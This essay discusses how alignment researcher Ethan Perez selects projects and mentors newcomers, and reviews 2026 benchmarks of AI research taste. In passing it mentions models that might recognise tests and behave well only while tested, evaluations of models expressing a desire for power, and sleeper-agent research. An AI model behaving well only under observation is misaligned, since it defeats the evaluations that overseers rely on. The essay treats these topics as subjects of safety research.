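In *How I select alignment research projects*, an interview from April 2024, Perez described two ways of choosing a project. In the top-down approach, he starts from a problem that needs solving and looks for a way to make progress on it. In the bottom-up approach, he starts from a promising technique or result, pushes it further, and works out along the way which problem it helps with. He couldn't say which he does more, since many projects mix the two. For example, his team took up adversarial robustness for top-down reasons but used early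 experiments to help choose between training a model to resist attacks and adding a separate monitor.

One of his bottom-up projects was about situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell whether someone is testing it. A model that can tell might behave well only during tests. Perez knew roughly why people worried about this but hadn't ranked it against other problems. He thought of a question to ask a model, tried it, and found the answer interesting enough to continue. He believes many areas of safety research are like this, with plenty of discussion that nobody has turned into an experiment.

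Perez relies on other people to check whether an idea matters. After a day or so of experiments, he writes up the results and the motivation and asks colleagues inside and outside Anthropic for comments. He also writes two-page proposals that describe the problem, a possible solution and the experiments. The most useful criticism at that stage is often that the project wouldn't be very important even if it succeeded completely. He finds people at Redwood Research especially good at spotting this.

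His main red flags concern speed. An experiment that takes more than a day doesn't fit the overnight loop, and a first experiment that takes a month to set up is worse. He allows exceptions, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard way to train chatbots. He guessed that it had taken OpenAI's researchers many months of work.

Perez shifts between the approaches depending on the circumstances. When a new generation of models appears, there are many easy experiments that nobody has tried, so he encourages collaborators to play with new capabilities as soon as they appear. When a problem has a deadline, he leans top-down. By 2024 he expected people would soon be able to do serious harm by getting past models' safeguards, which made robustness urgent.

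He also changes course quickly. In a background project that took about 20% of his time, he wanted to test whether models would express a desire for power or other bad tendencies. He wrote some questions himself and had Surge, a data-labeling company, write more, but each round took about a week. One Friday he told his collaborators that he would spend the weekend getting a language model to write the tests. By the end of the weekend he had a working set, and he dropped his main project to work on this one.

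A newcomer would find that hard to copy. Perez could compare two projects because he had both under way, but he advises junior researchers to work on only one. He estimates that a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project contributes close to nothing, because meetings, reading and learning the code use up the time, and that about ten hours are productive in a 30-hour week. He suggests that juniors keep track of alternatives by talking to people and writing short proposals, then pause their project for a week if something looks better. He thinks a purely bottom-up approach probably works less well for juniors, unless a mentor gives them a good direction or checks the one they have.

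### A critic and a reply

A commenter on the interview described the method as working forward from whatever seems quick and easy, while paying attention to what other people talk about. The commenter expected it to reliably produce publications but have "basically-zero counterfactual impact", because somebody else would probably have done something similar.

Some of Perez's own stories support this. As an intern at DeepMind, he was searching through collections of Google queries for hard questions to ask models when a colleague suggested having a model write them. The idea became a paper on using language models to find other models' flaws. Perez said in the interview that it now sounds obvious. If other people were about to think of it too, the paper's main contribution was to come out earlier. The sleeper agents project, which he gives as an example of top-down work, came about partly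 because Evan Hubinger took a week to think about which model organisms the team should build.

In his reply, Perez wrote that people who don't like his research shouldn't take his advice on choosing projects. He thinks some existing research agendas are promising but short of people, and that a fast team can sometimes double the amount of good work on one. He accepted that his approach is wrong for anyone who thinks existing agendas are unpromising or already get too much attention.

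So Perez and the commenter disagree mainly about whether the field needs ideas or execution more. If another team would have published the same result a year later, the project saved a year. That matters little if nobody acts on the result, but a lot if developers need it for their next model. The commenter didn't name a paper that had made no difference, and Perez didn't name one that would never have existed without him.

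Their argument was about how Perez chooses projects, and neither mentioned mentoring. Any conclusion about mentoring is an inference, but a fairly direct one, because newcomers work on projects that mentors chose and learn partly by watching those mentors. If the commenter is right, the better Perez is at passing on his judgment, the more researchers will choose projects badly.

### What newcomers get to practice

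*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a test of AI models' research taste, divides taste into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Perez's newcomers get plenty of practice at designing and interpreting experiments, but much less at picking problems.

At weekly meetings, scholars propose a ranked list of next steps, and Perez accepts or changes the ranking. A scholar who guesses Perez's choice beforehand can learn from each wrong guess without wasting a day on the wrong experiment. A project of six to eight months allows roughly 26 to 35 such guesses. Experiments run overnight also provide many results that can prove both the scholar and Perez wrong.

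A scholar picks a problem only once per project, usually from a list. For *TASTE*, an Anthropic Fellows project on whether AI can judge research proposals, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 93 of the proposals that mentors had pitched to recent fellows. Full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute wrote these proposals. For the January 2026 cohort, 74 candidate proposals were ranked at a selection meeting before the pitches. Much of the criticism Perez values most, that a project wouldn't matter even if it worked, therefore comes before the fellows are involved.

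The emphasis on speed narrows the list further. A month of preparation would take up nearly half of a ten-week program, so mentors have good reason not to offer projects that need it. Newcomers then get no practice at judging when that much preparation is worthwhile.

The need to publish a paper also encourages scholars to choose safe projects. At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, MATS found that over 60% of scholars saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety. That share had fallen during the program, and MATS suggested that scholars had focused on publishable projects instead of repeatedly changing direction. This focus helps them get jobs, but MATS's definition of taste includes knowing when to change direction.

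MATS gives scholars some practice in arguing that their work matters. Scholars in the program wrote research plans graded out of 100 points, with 60 points for explaining a risk and how the research would reduce it. But a scholar can write a good plan for a problem that the mentor picked.

Other mentors leave more of the choice of problem to scholars. In summer 2023, about a quarter of MATS scholars had complete control over their research direction. Some mentors put less emphasis on output and encourage scholars to change direction often so that they develop taste. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models, asked applicants that winter to spend about ten hours working on a small open problem. He then took 30 people through a month of remote training that ended in a short research project, and kept ten. The coding test for applicants to Perez's 2024 stream would not have shown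 whether they could find a research direction.

There is still a good case for teaching execution first. It's hard to judge whether a problem is tractable without having tried to solve a few. If newcomers choose their own first problem and the project fails, they may not know whether the choice or the execution was at fault. Working on a mentor's problem can also help people find out what they disagree with. Perez said some of his collaborators came to dislike his way of doing research and discovered what interested them instead.

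Perez gives people more freedom once they have led two projects. But two projects take 12 to 16 months, at six to eight months each, and many people will have left by then. Even Gema and Hägele, the fellows who went on to write a second paper with him, took that paper's theory from another Anthropic researcher's essay.

### Attempts to measure taste

MATS has tried to measure taste with surveys. Halfway through the winter 2023–24 program, mentors rated 56 of the 63 scholars on a ten-point scale. Scholars also rated themselves at the beginning and end.

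| Skill | Mentors' average rating | Average change in scholars' self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Depth (technical skill) | 7.4 | +1.53 |
| Breadth (knowledge of the field) | 6.9 | +1.93 |
| Taste | 7.2 | +1.35 |

On the taste scale, a 5 meant scholars could tell when they were stuck but couldn't necessarily find a better direction. An 8 meant they could usually find and pursue a fruitful direction on their own. An average of 7.2 is high for people halfway through a training program, and it may partly reflect whom MATS admits.

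Only the scholars' figures can show improvement, because the mentors gave just one rating. But there was no comparison group, and people who have just finished a program may expect to have improved. The question was also about how well scholars could "iterate on research direction", which someone can do well without choosing a problem. Perez isn't on MATS's list of mentors for that cohort, although a comment on the Astra announcement had said he would mentor in both programs that winter.

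Perez mentored in the summer 2023 MATS cohort. Scholars in that cohort rated how much MATS improved their research skills, giving it an average of 6.9 out of 10 for iterating on a research direction and 5.9 for developing a "theory of change", an account of how their research would make AI safer. Perhaps eight of the 60 scholars were Perez's, so these averages are weak evidence about his mentoring.

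It is also hard to say what a good choice is, because experienced researchers often disagree. Baig and colleagues had Claude write 135 research proposals and asked ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, to score them. Four of the researchers read each proposal. When two researchers independently scored the same pair of proposals, they preferred the same one only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

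The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Agreement with people outside the pair was still only 49% across all judgments, but it was 68% for those in which a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion. Many disagreements were about how well a technique would work, how future AI would behave, or how much weight to give to importance, tractability and novelty. In 17% of cases, one of the researchers had misread the proposal.

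This is a problem for scholars who learn by predicting a mentor, because they could become very good at predicting Perez's choices and still do badly at predicting another experienced researcher's. But the experiment may exaggerate the disagreement. A reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion. Colleagues who comment on one of Perez's two-page documents can take longer and ask him what he meant.

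### Will cheaper experiments make taste scarcer?

As AI agents take over more of the coding, people who can pick good problems may become the scarcest researchers. Recent results suggest this is partly right, because models have improved much more at designing experiments than at judging which projects are worth doing.

In Sherburn's test, a model receives one of eight fixed problems, all typical of research at leading AI companies, and decides which experiments to run. A separate AI agent writes the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computing time for experiments, a 2.3-fold advantage. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage could be small.

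Neither the models in that test nor the Claude agents that Anthropic described in August 2026 had to decide which problems mattered. The Claude agents trained other models to do better on public tests for failures such as deception and flattery.

Models do much worse at judging proposals. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals that one of their researchers had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as that researcher 60% of the time. They estimate that other experts would do so 77% of the time.

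With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so Fable 5 was barely better than guessing. The labels also record only what experts preferred, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would have led to useful research. An earlier test, *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025), instead asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. Models did badly on that too, but Mahajan and colleagues suspected that citations were a poor measure of taste.

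Part of the models' difficulty may be easy to fix. Fable 5 matched the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it matched them on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. On those pairs, models tended to favor the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points.

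AI can also write proposals that pass for human work. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues secretly entered two AI-written proposals in the selection meeting for the Anthropic Fellows Program. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and nobody noticed that they were written by AI. But people had picked those two from a batch of 40, so the results partly reflect human taste.

There are also reasons to doubt that taste will become scarcer. AI still can't do every kind of execution well. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

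When experiments become easy to run, a bad guess matters less. Suppose one in ten ideas works for a researcher who picks at random, and three in ten work for a researcher with good taste. If each can test only one idea, the researcher with good taste is three times as likely to succeed. If each can test ten, the chance of at least one success is about 97% with good taste and 65% with random picks, so taste still helps, but much less.

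This argument is strong for choosing methods, because an experiment can show whether a method works, but it is weaker for choosing problems. A team can run many experiments on flattery without learning whether flattery deserves more attention than deception. That depends partly on what future AI systems will be like, which nobody can test yet. So the ability to choose problems will probably become more valuable, while the ability to choose the next experiment may not.

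If so, Perez's newcomers get the most practice at the part of research taste that AI is learning fastest. Programs could easily change this by having fellows rank the candidate proposals before the selection meeting, then hear why the mentors ranked them differently. In the January 2026 cohort, each fellow would have judged 74 proposals before choosing a project.
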